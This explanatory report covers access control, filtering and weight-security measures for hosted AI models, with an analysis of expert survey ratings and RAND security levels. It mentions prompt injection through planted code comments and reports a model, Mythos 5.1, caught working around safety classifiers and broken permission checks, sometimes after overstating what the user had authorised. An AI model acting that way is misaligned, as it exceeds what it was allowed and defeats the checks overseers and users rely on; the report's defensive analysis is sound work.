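# Access control and interface hardening for deployed AI systems: why experts rate them important but hard to improve

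## What do access control and interface hardening mean for an AI model?

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, and they then contain nearly all of the model's abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint.

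Most users never have direct access to a model's weights, which the developer keeps on its servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which passes each request to the model and returns the answer. Chat applications work the same way but are easier to use. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Access control and interface hardening mostly concern hosted models, because their developers still control how people reach them.

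Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may do which things with a model or system. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as granting or denying specific requests to use information and services, or to enter a building. In interface hardening, the developer reduces and checks what can pass through the points of contact with the model or system, so that each point permits only the intended uses. For example, an API that returns only text gives outsiders less information about the model than one that also returns the model's probability for each word. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) classifies access control as applied security engineering, and most of the basic ideas in access control are older than AI.

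Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation decides what that party may do. IEEE's overview *Authentication* puts this check first. Under the definition in NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity, logging in shows only that a person controls something tied to the account, such as a password or a device. Confirming that the person is who the account claims is a separate step, called identity proofing, and a service can run without it.

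Least privilege is the principle of giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends it to "processes acting on behalf of users". These now include many AI models that work as agents, acting through tools such as email, files, browsers or code.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a software engineer has an account with the provider of a hosted model. She asks the model to check her company's code for security flaws and email its findings to a colleague. The model runs as an agent with access to the code and her email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model family released that July, describes most of the checks such a request would go through.

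Each request arrives with a credential, either a logged-in session or an API key, which is a long secret string that identifies a customer's program. The provider's servers check the credential to determine which models the account may use, how much, and with which restrictions. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity help for people and organisations that have verified who they are, so two engineers may get different answers to the same question. People can get around these checks by stealing a key or opening many accounts under false names. Checking accounts is also less effective when a business builds its own product on the API, because thousands of strangers may use one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

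An account check can only enforce rules about facts that the provider knows. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could tell accounts apart, but according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

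The request next reaches the input filter, a separate program, usually a trained classifier, that blocks some requests. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether the conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model works out which threat category the content belongs to, if any, and blocks content in the high-risk ones. The engineer's request would almost certainly set off the fast classifier, because hunting for security flaws is a cybersecurity task. The customer could abuse this step by presenting a harmful request as a harmless one. The filter may also block the honest engineer by mistake. For Fable 5, Anthropic limits the effect of a block by passing the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved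 no such fallback.

The model then reads the request, along with the provider's standing instructions and the engineer's code. It also decides whether to help, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Information about the account can affect this decision. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, the company trained the model to be more conservative about helping users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The customer can try to talk the model out of a refusal. Anyone who wrote part of the material the model reads could also try to abuse it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The model may therefore treat a comment in the code as an instruction,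 a problem known as prompt injection.

While the model writes, an output filter checks the answer. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity during generation. When the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the text on its way to the user until another check has settled the matter. OpenAI also published the recall of its monitoring, meaning the share of dangerous cases that it flags, on a deliberately difficult test set:

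| Domain | Checking the request | Checking the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the figures in each row describe the same conversations, checking both requests and answers helps a good deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity, where the check on requests adds less than one percentage point to the check on answers. The two checks in cybersecurity would then be missing largely the same cases. A provider therefore cannot rely on multiplying the miss rates of its layers to estimate the overall miss rate. The test set leans towards borderline and high-risk material, so the figures do not describe everyday traffic.

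The answer now reaches the engineer, and the provider loses control of it. She can save it, publish it, act on it, or add it to a dataset for training another model. Any one answer may look harmless, so OpenAI also runs automated systems that search for patterns across conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may face closer monitoring, tighter blocking, suspension or a ban, but only after its user has received at least some answers.

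Because the model is an agent, its last step is to produce a tool call, a structured instruction to send the email. The software around the model carries out the call with the engineer's permissions. Someone must decide beforehand which tools the agent may use and which actions need her approval. OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, and in its tests the largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes communication and 0.93 on a general set. These confirmations depend on the model's trained behaviour, so they are weaker than a restriction enforced by the surrounding software, which would still apply even if the model misbehaved.

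An outsider could abuse the tool call by planting text in the code, and a user could abuse it by having the agent reach something she isn't allowed to. The model can also cause trouble itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. After each tool call the result goes back to the model as new input, and a long task may repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

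### Four boundaries

The engineer's request involves four boundaries, and different people stand on either side of each.

Access controls on a model's weights guard against intruders and the developer's own staff. Customers have no reason to read the weights, so the developer can aim to give almost nobody access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists the standard controls: permissions based on a person's role, encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. OpenAI adds egress controls, which limit what data can leave its systems, and a programme against insider threats.

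The public API accepts requests from strangers, so the aim is to limit what they can send and receive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that every application reach the model through a narrow, hardened API with defences against the removal of the weights. User accounts are a third boundary, where the provider ties requests to a customer it can limit or ban. When account controls are weak, the provider must rely more on the API's filters, which have only the text of a request to distinguish a hospital's security team from a burglar.

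Unlike the other three, an agent's permissions mainly protect the customer rather than the model's developer. If the engineer's agent sends a list of unrepaired flaws to the wrong address, her employer suffers, and the developer may lose only reputation. The employer also often decides what the agent can reach. A developer that has carefully secured its weights, API and accounts may still have no say over whether a customer connects an agent to every mailbox in the company.

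### Misuse and extraction

Misuse and extraction are the two harms that recur throughout this subject. Misuse means that someone with access to a model gets harmful help from it. Extraction means that someone obtains the model itself without permission, either by taking the weights or by building a working imitation. NIST classifies attacks that get around restrictions on a model's output as "misuse enablement", and model extraction as a privacy breach in which the model is the secret.

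Commercial safeguards follow the same division. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with certain requests that look like distillation, which means training a "student" model on another model's outputs. Distillation needs its own category because the content of the requests and answers can be harmless. A student can learn from good answers about tax law or school algebra, which a filter for dangerous biology would not block. Most controls likewise address one of these risks much better than the other.

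| Control | Effect on misuse through the API | Effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored weights | None | Hinders theft of the file, but not imitation from answers |
| Filtering dangerous topics | Blocks some harmful requests | Little, if the copier asks ordinary questions |
| Capping requests per account | Little, since one harmful answer fits under the cap | Slows the copier, who may open more accounts |
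| Returning text without word probabilities | None | Removes information useful for copying |
| Verifying customers' identity | Makes bans harder to escape | Makes it harder to spread copying over many accounts |

The harms affect each other. Many safeguards are in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version. The stolen file also comes without account checks or output filters. This kind of extraction therefore allows large-scale misuse that the developer can neither see nor stop. In the other direction, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the possibility that a model's refusals would limit what a distiller can recreate, at least for dangerous abilities, because the student model has no examples to learn from where the teacher declined to answer. That would protect the public more than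 it would protect the developer's investment.

### How a model differs from a file

Computer security developed around objects like files. An operating system checks the user against a list of permissions and either opens the file or denies access. The owner knows what the file contains before deciding who may read it, and the system applies that decision the same way every time.

A hosted model fits this pattern only when the provider decides whether to admit a customer. After that, nearly everything that matters depends on what the customer asks and what the model writes in reply, and nobody can list the possible replies in advance. A defender and an attacker may also ask in identical words where a program is weak. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block such ambiguous requests along with plainly harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls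 a safety margin and made much wider for this model than for any earlier one. A new classifier that the company trained in June 2026 to stop a reported bypass blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more innocent coding requests. The operator of a filter usually has to choose how many honest customers to turn away for each dishonest one it stops, whereas a file's owner can remove one name from the list without inconveniencing anyone else on it.

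Least privilege is hard to apply to a model for a related reason. An administrator can give an employee access to three folders out of a hundred, but a developer has no comparably clean way to give a customer a model's ability to repair software without its ability to attack it. Developers instead put different safeguards around the same abilities. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with Fable 5 carrying additional safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 having some of them lifted for a small number of trusted partners. If a Fable 5 safeguard fails, the model still has the ability that the safeguard was blocking.

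No one can yet prove that such safeguards hold. Some cryptographic methods have been mathematically proven secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no equivalent proof. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work in tests, and a new attack may still defeat them.

Copying a model also differs from copying a file. Someone who reads a file already has a copy of it, but each answer from a model reveals only a little about the model, and no single answer amounts to theft. *Structured access* (2022), which discusses how developers can let people use a model while limiting what they do with it, notes that a user can train a new model on the existing one's outputs. Such a user differs from a legitimate customer in how many requests they make and why, and the provider can count the requests but has to guess at their purpose.

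These difficulties apply to models that stay on the provider's servers. *Structured access* says that locally installed systems are hard to control because the software runs on the user's own computer. NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, likewise says that people who run open-weight models on their own machines are harder to monitor than people who go through an API. But it also sees a benefit, because hospitals and banks can use these models without sending their data to the developer.

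## What did the experts say, and how much can their ratings bear?

The main published evidence that experts think access control is hard to improve is a survey that O'Brien and colleagues released in May 2025. They wanted to show funders which kinds of technical research would be cost-effective ways to make AI safer. They listed 105 research areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, choosing mainly people who had written important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them, about one in ten, chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated areas within them. They produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

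Respondents scored how much they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

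Access control and interface hardening scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Of the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both scales, only two scored higher on importance and only four scored lower on tractability. The 2.00-point gap between the scores was the widest in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two scores to measure its promise, and access control ranked 44th.

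### What the raters were judging

Respondents saw a short description of each area before they rated it. The one for access control and interface hardening listed several kinds of work:

- minimal, verifiable interfaces to the weights, which have so few functions that someone can check that they allow nothing else
- multi-party authorisation, which requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action
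- attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running on which hardware
- finer-grained authentication and authorisation, which check each request even if it comes from inside the company's own network
- "AI firewalls", which resemble the input and output filters described earlier.

Raters had to give all of this a single score. A rater who thought firewalls were hopeless and minimal interfaces were nearly finished might have answered 3 for tractability, and so might one who thought both were moderately hard. So we can't tell from the score which part of the work is difficult.

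The description is mostly about the model weights and leaves out the permissions of AI agents. Elsewhere in the survey, nine people rated tools for monitoring agents 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, and nine rated research on whether agents can safely have particular tools 4.11 and 3.89. But the survey had no area for building the systems that control what agents may do, which is different work from monitoring or testing them.

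The wording of the questions also makes a wide gap between importance and tractability fairly easy to produce. Raters judged importance by imagining that the problems were solved and the solutions in use, but they judged tractability by what a modest sum would add. A proposal to rebuild every AI data centre to military standards might well also score high on importance and low on tractability.

Raters could doubt the tractability statement for several reasons. The sum may be too small, or the obstacle may be something research money can't fix, such as a company's unwillingness to inconvenience its own engineers. Companies may already be paying for the most useful work. Or the work may succeed, but nobody may be able to measure the improvement. O'Brien and colleagues favour the explanation that the sum is too small. They write that areas like this one probably need larger programmes lasting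 several years, and they name access control among the areas that governments are well placed to fund. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not ask whether $100 million would have been enough.

### What four ratings can show

Only four people rated the area. Their ratings, whole numbers from 1 to 5, averaged 4.75, so three people must have given a 5 and one a 4. All four therefore agreed that the area was important, three of them strongly.

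The tractability score is much harder to interpret, because seven different sets of answers average 2.75. The ratings may have been 3, 3, 3 and 2, with most of the group neutral. They may have been 5, 2, 2 and 2, with three people disagreeing and one strongly agreeing that $10 million would make a real difference. Or they may have been 4, 4, 2 and 1, with half the raters considering the area tractable. O'Brien and colleagues published the spread of ratings for only 15 areas, not including this one. The average is closer to "neutral" than to "disagree", so it would be an exaggeration to say that experts consider the area intractable.

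With so few ratings, one person can change the results a good deal. If one rater had scored tractability one point higher, the area would have ranked 34th for promise instead of 44th. A point lower would have put it 52nd. The gap is slightly more robust. A single one-point change could narrow it to 1.75, which would still be the widest. Two such changes could narrow it to 1.50, behind the 1.57 of supply-chain integrity (checking where hardware and software come from and whether anyone has tampered with them). Closing the gap would take changes totaling eight points across the eight ratings.

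Chance is probably also part of why this area ranks first. The survey compares 76 areas, many with only four or five raters, so some gaps will be unusually wide by luck, and the widest is more likely than most to be an overestimate. If the survey were repeated with new raters, the gap here would probably be smaller, even if expert opinion had not changed.

It is also unclear how much the four raters knew about running access controls. Respondents were anonymous. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field, and only one worked mainly for a government. The group may have included nobody who protects weights at an AI company. But if the raters did work in this field, their doubts about a $10 million investment deserve some extra weight, because researchers have an incentive to tell funders that money for their own field would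 be well spent.

The ratings come from four people who considered themselves qualified to judge. All four thought the area important, but on average they were unconvinced that $10 million would achieve much. Four answers are too few to show that access control is harder to improve than other parts of AI security.

### How similar areas scored

Related areas provide some further evidence. The table gives the number of raters in brackets.

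| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 2.00 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 1.57 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 1.25 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 1.14 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 0.50 |
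| Model robustness and oracle protection | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 0.33 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 0.00 |

Weight security here means encrypting the weights and guarding the keys. Confidential computing runs a model inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. The experts rated both high in importance and middling in tractability, as they did access control. According to O'Brien and colleagues, six of the ten widest gaps in the survey were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security.

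The pattern across these security areas probably reflects the views of between seven and eleven people. All six areas in the survey's category on the cybersecurity of AI models, which includes access control, have exactly four importance ratings, and all seven areas in the category on hardware and infrastructure have exactly seven. Most likely the same four people rated every area in the first category and the same seven rated every area in the second, and some people may have rated both.

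Comparisons within a category are more reliable than comparisons between categories, because they are less affected by how generous each rater was. The four cybersecurity raters gave a tractability score of 4.25 to research that measures how much advanced AI adds to cyber threats, so they were not pessimistic about everything. They seem to have thought that $10 million would achieve more in studying the danger than in building defences against it.

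The same people gave their lowest scores to "model robustness and oracle protection", which ranked 73rd out of 76 for promise. An oracle here is a system that an attacker can query but not look inside, and the area includes preventing people from copying a model by collecting its answers. The raters evidently worried much more about someone gaining access to the weights than about someone imitating the model through its API. They answered before the large copying campaigns that came to light in 2026, and might answer differently now. The definition of importance may also have lowered this score, since copying can cost a developer a great deal without killing anyone or causing $10 billion of damage.

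Jailbreaks are requests worded to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Defending against them scored 3.25 for tractability, the same as weight security, but the gap between its importance and tractability scores was much smaller because raters considered it less important. Access control's tractability score was only slightly higher than oracle protection's, but its importance score was 1.75 points higher. Its wide gap therefore comes at least as much from how serious raters thought the problem was as from how hard they thought it would be to solve.

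The published survey results give little indication of why the experts thought this area would be hard to improve. The survey included open questions about the main obstacles to progress, but the published comments concern other areas. O'Brien and colleagues say only that many of the areas with wide gaps need complex solutions spanning several technical domains, such as hardware, software security and machine learning.

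### What other experts have said since

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, comes closest to repeating the exercise. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of each project on a list, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. Researchers then counted how many groups were already working on each one. No item on the list exactly matched access control and interface hardening, but four of the ten most important areas overlap with it or with the permissions of agents. Those four also had the lowest cost-effectiveness scores of the 20 areas in the published table. A shared library of security guidance, which had the highest score, is included below for comparison.

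| Area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Mathematical proof of security properties | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Shared library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The importance figures come from ratings of 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A top rating therefore counts ten times as much as the next one down. An average of 46 is what a panel would produce if four in ten gave the top rating and everyone else gave the second highest. The cost-effectiveness score is

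importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the combined figure for effort and existing activity, which is roughly 1,500 for agent permissions and about 4 for the library of guidance.

This looks like the 2025 result, but a low score can mean either that the work is hard or that many groups are already doing it. Existing activity probably explains much of the low score for confidential computing, because cloud providers and chipmakers already sell the technology and AI companies are working with them to apply it. *AI Security Priorities* describes permission frameworks made for AI as still "relatively nascent", which suggests that effort matters more there. It also gives a reason why multi-party authorisation, one of the mechanisms in the 2025 description, will be hard to extend to agents. Multi-party authorisation works because human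 reviewers make largely independent mistakes, but AI agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots.

The two exercises are not completely independent. The example O'Brien and colleagues cite for access control is work by Nevo and colleagues, and Sella Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. That paper discloses that some of its other authors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing agents. They could have a reason to emphasise the importance of agent permissions, though the workshop participants provided the ratings. It is harder to see why they would want such work to look less cost-effective.

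Other recent exercises are less informative on this question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, but it ranks risks and explicitly does not assess how tractable the solutions are. In April 2026 the US National Academies held a workshop on research priorities at the request of the National Science Foundation. Its programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes sessions on adapting least privilege to AI systems, on identity and access control for agents, and on how to assess and benchmark AI security. The programme contains no ratings, but it shows that the organisers regarded these as open research problems. If the field has no agreed way to measure AI security, that alone could make a rater hesitate to predict "measurable" progress within two years.

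*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The institute invited 350 national security practitioners, and 111 responded between April and July 2026. Of those who responded, 39% placed cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems among the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. This broadly supports the high importance rating from 2025, although the survey did not ask specifically about access control.

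The practitioners blamed institutions more than technology for the difficulty of defence. Asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and business. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the experts expected basic cybersecurity failures to be the main cause of several dangers, including the theft of model weights. It quotes the institute's conclusion that the bottleneck is "deploying cyber defense at scale, not the technology itself".

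That conclusion is compatible with the low tractability score but implies a different remedy. If the main problem is getting organisations to use existing defences, a larger research programme of the kind O'Brien and colleagues recommend would not solve it. Each group may also have tended to see the obstacles it knows best. The 2025 respondents were mostly technical researchers, whereas 87% of those surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had worked for the US government and only 16% listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. How much of the problem is missing technology and how much is lack of deployment may also vary by control, but neither survey was detailed enough to show this.

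## How can access to a model's weights be narrowed?

The 2025 survey cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials, about how to keep different kinds of attackers from stealing a leading model's weights. From this work they developed a scale of five security levels. For each level, the report lists the attackers a system should be able to stop and the measures that would probably be enough to stop them.

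| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main additions for protecting weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people | 2 |
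| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in most of their operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

Layers are independent if each would still hold after all the others failed. The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company may defend its network very well and still lose the weights because someone left a copy on a poorly guarded server.

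Claims about which attackers a set of measures would stop rest mostly on expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. There are too few public cases to settle this, or for anyone outside the companies to compare defences by their record. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited sources about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

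Several groups have since built on RAND's levels. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the most detailed successor, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the top level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. In July 2026, RAND extended the levels to research knowledge, which is much harder to protect than weights.

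### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights has to be guarded. Under RAND's SL2, researchers may copy weights to other servers as long as the same rules apply to every copy and the company searches for stray ones. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot make further copies on their own. Each full copy, for example to open a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

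RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access at SL3. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Nobody keeps access permanently. The caps reduce the number of employees whom a spy could bribe or impersonate, but they make the remaining few more valuable targets. They were among the most disputed parts of the work. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

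Commercial pressure pushes providers to keep more copies of the weights. Developers usually train models on purpose-built clusters that they control closely. Serving customers, by contrast, requires spreading the weights across rented chips, shared data centres and several regions, as *CloakLM* (2026) explains. The same weights may stay in use for millions of requests, which gives an intruder a stable target. RAND's SL3 rules out storing weights on machines shared with other organisations, so a provider that needs to add capacity quickly may have to choose between the hardware it can rent and the hardware that meets SL3.

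### An interface that never returns the weights

Most people who work with a model need to run it, train it further or measure something about it, but don't need to read its weights. RAND therefore recommends that even authorised staff access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and describes three arrangements that could serve different kinds of work.

The narrowest form of access is a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns only text or the model's probabilities for each word. Researchers who train the model further could have two more functions, neither of which returns the weights. One runs numerical inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other takes signals about how those results should change and passes them back through the model.

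Reviewers must look for functions that could leak the weights gradually as well as those that copy them outright. If a function returns one chosen weight, anyone could call it repeatedly until they had all of them. RAND also wants the code behind the interface to be short, with as little outside software as possible, because every additional feature may contain a flaw. At SL4 the interface moves into specialised hardware that supports only a few simple requests and cannot run arbitrary programs.

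A reviewed interface stops an employee, or someone using an employee's stolen login, from downloading the weights, but it does not stop distillation. Its main drawback is that it hinders researchers with unusual questions. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work internally give full access to the weights and so fail RAND's test.

For such work, RAND allows staff to run any code they like, as long as the server releases data only very slowly. Staff can also have unlimited access on computers with no outside connections, in a sealed room that no devices may enter or leave. The room is the most flexible option but also the most expensive to extend to more people. Its security depends on people being able to take out very little information in their heads or on paper.

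Thiergart and colleagues are stricter about the machines that hold the weights, which they call weight enclaves. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and they prohibit interactive coding, in which a programmer types a command, looks at the result and tries another. They move quick experiments to a wider internal network without direct access to the weights. These include experiments that AI models write and run themselves, which the team expects to be a main use. An engineer investigating why a model has started to misbehave would have to write a diagnostic program, have it tested and signed, and repeat the process if the program measured the wrong thing.

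### Approval by more than one person

Someone who can change the interface could remove its protections. From SL3, RAND therefore calls for multi-party authorisation of changes to sensitive code, and it stresses that no emergency option or alternative route should let anyone skip the second approval. Sensitive actions also need a review by security staff, which may delay them considerably.

The rule stops a lone disgruntled employee or an attacker who has taken over one employee's account, but not two people who conspire or an attacker who controls two accounts. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, between proposing a change to the interface and approving it. Otherwise, an intruder with several stolen accounts could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

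Thiergart and colleagues extend the rule to operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them. At least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A company can enforce this cryptographically, by splitting a secret so that neither person's part works alone, which is stronger than an office procedure that a manager could waive. Two authorised people must be present at all times in rooms with access to protected systems, and everyone else needs an escort.

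The main drawback of these controls is delay. A team repairing a failing service at three in the morning needs a second qualified person awake, and a 24-hour delay could leave customers without the service for a day. Under NIST's guidance, which the draft standard incorporates, organisations should consider the danger of requiring a second approver when public safety depends on an immediate response. The protection a second approver adds depends on who that person is. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to withstand a state's intelligence service, and they leave open whether governments will have to help.

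### Limits on outgoing data

Leading models are very large. RAND put them at a terabyte or more in 2024, and a thief who wants the weights has to move much of that out of the building. A limit on outgoing data makes this slow even if the thief has defeated every other defence. The time needed is roughly

time = (share of the weights needed × size of the weights) ÷ data allowed out per year.

At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving a protected installation each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, with hardware such as low-capacity cables enforcing the limit. Copying the full weights would then take 20 years. A thief may not need all of them, though, because models often work well when each weight is stored with less precision, and part of a model may be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth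 of the full size, which cuts the time to two years.

Limits on individual researchers can easily allow too much access in total. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If a tenth of a one-terabyte model were enough for an attacker, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to extract it, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The quotas therefore only work if the company also limits the total, for which RAND's example is 1% of the model's size per year. A single researcher who used the full quota on this model would exceed that limit.

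RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows 50 gigabytes of output, or about 68,000 answers a day of 2,000 characters each. That is plenty for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot. A provider could run many protected installations, each with its own limit, but each would hold another copy of the weights, and an intruder with access to several could collect a different part of the weights from each.

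A limit on output volume does not distinguish real answers from stolen data disguised as answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check whether a server's outputs are consistent with the model having generated them. This is meant to help companies move from SL3 to SL4 by making covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Such checks would be particularly useful for public services, where a tight limit on total output is impractical.

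Output limits depend on models being much larger than the data that legitimately leaves the system. If small models become dangerous enough to need this protection, RAND expects that output limits may become unworkable. They also do little to protect small pieces of information, such as the model's design or a good research idea.

### How attestation controls the key

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment could read them. Confidential computing keeps decryption inside protected hardware, and attestation lets the developer check a machine before trusting it with the decryption key.

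1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the protected hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading. The fingerprint is a short string of digits, and even a tiny change to the software produces a different one.
2. **Signature.** The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in and that the rest of the computer cannot read. It normally includes a fresh random number from the developer, so that nobody can replay an old signature.
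3. **Check.** The holder of the decryption key, usually a separate server that the developer runs, verifies that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. **Release.** If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected hardware can open. The hardware decrypts the weights in its own memory and runs the model.

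If an administrator changes the software to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes too, and the key is not released. The same goes for a cloud provider's staff or an intruder who has taken over the rest of the machine. RAND proposes a stricter arrangement for SL4, in which the protected hardware would generate the key itself and be the only place that stores it, so there would be no key server to steal it from.

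Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights, the chip will still sign the program's fingerprint. RAND therefore adds the condition that the program must be audited and able to output only the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues note that current systems also cannot prevent someone from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

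Researchers have also published physical attacks that weaken this kind of hardware. Chipmakers generally exclude such attacks from their security guarantees, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so buyers have to protect the room as well as the chip. This matters most for a developer that rents machines in buildings it does not control.

Confidential computing inconveniences staff mainly because every software update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to review and approve the new version before any machine can load the weights. Engineers also can no longer look freely into the memory of a machine that is behaving strangely. Even so, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement and feasible in the near term, although in mid-2024 they did not consider the version for AI chips ready for everyday use. The only other point on which they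 overwhelmingly agreed was the importance of well-built ordinary security, without which more advanced measures are hard to use effectively.

### What developers report

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to securing their weights against criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

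Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives the most concrete recent account. In early April, the company's security team concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was attractive enough to draw well-resourced attackers, and employees were using so many autonomous agents that existing controls and monitoring could not keep up. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired older shared services and expanded monitoring of its machines.

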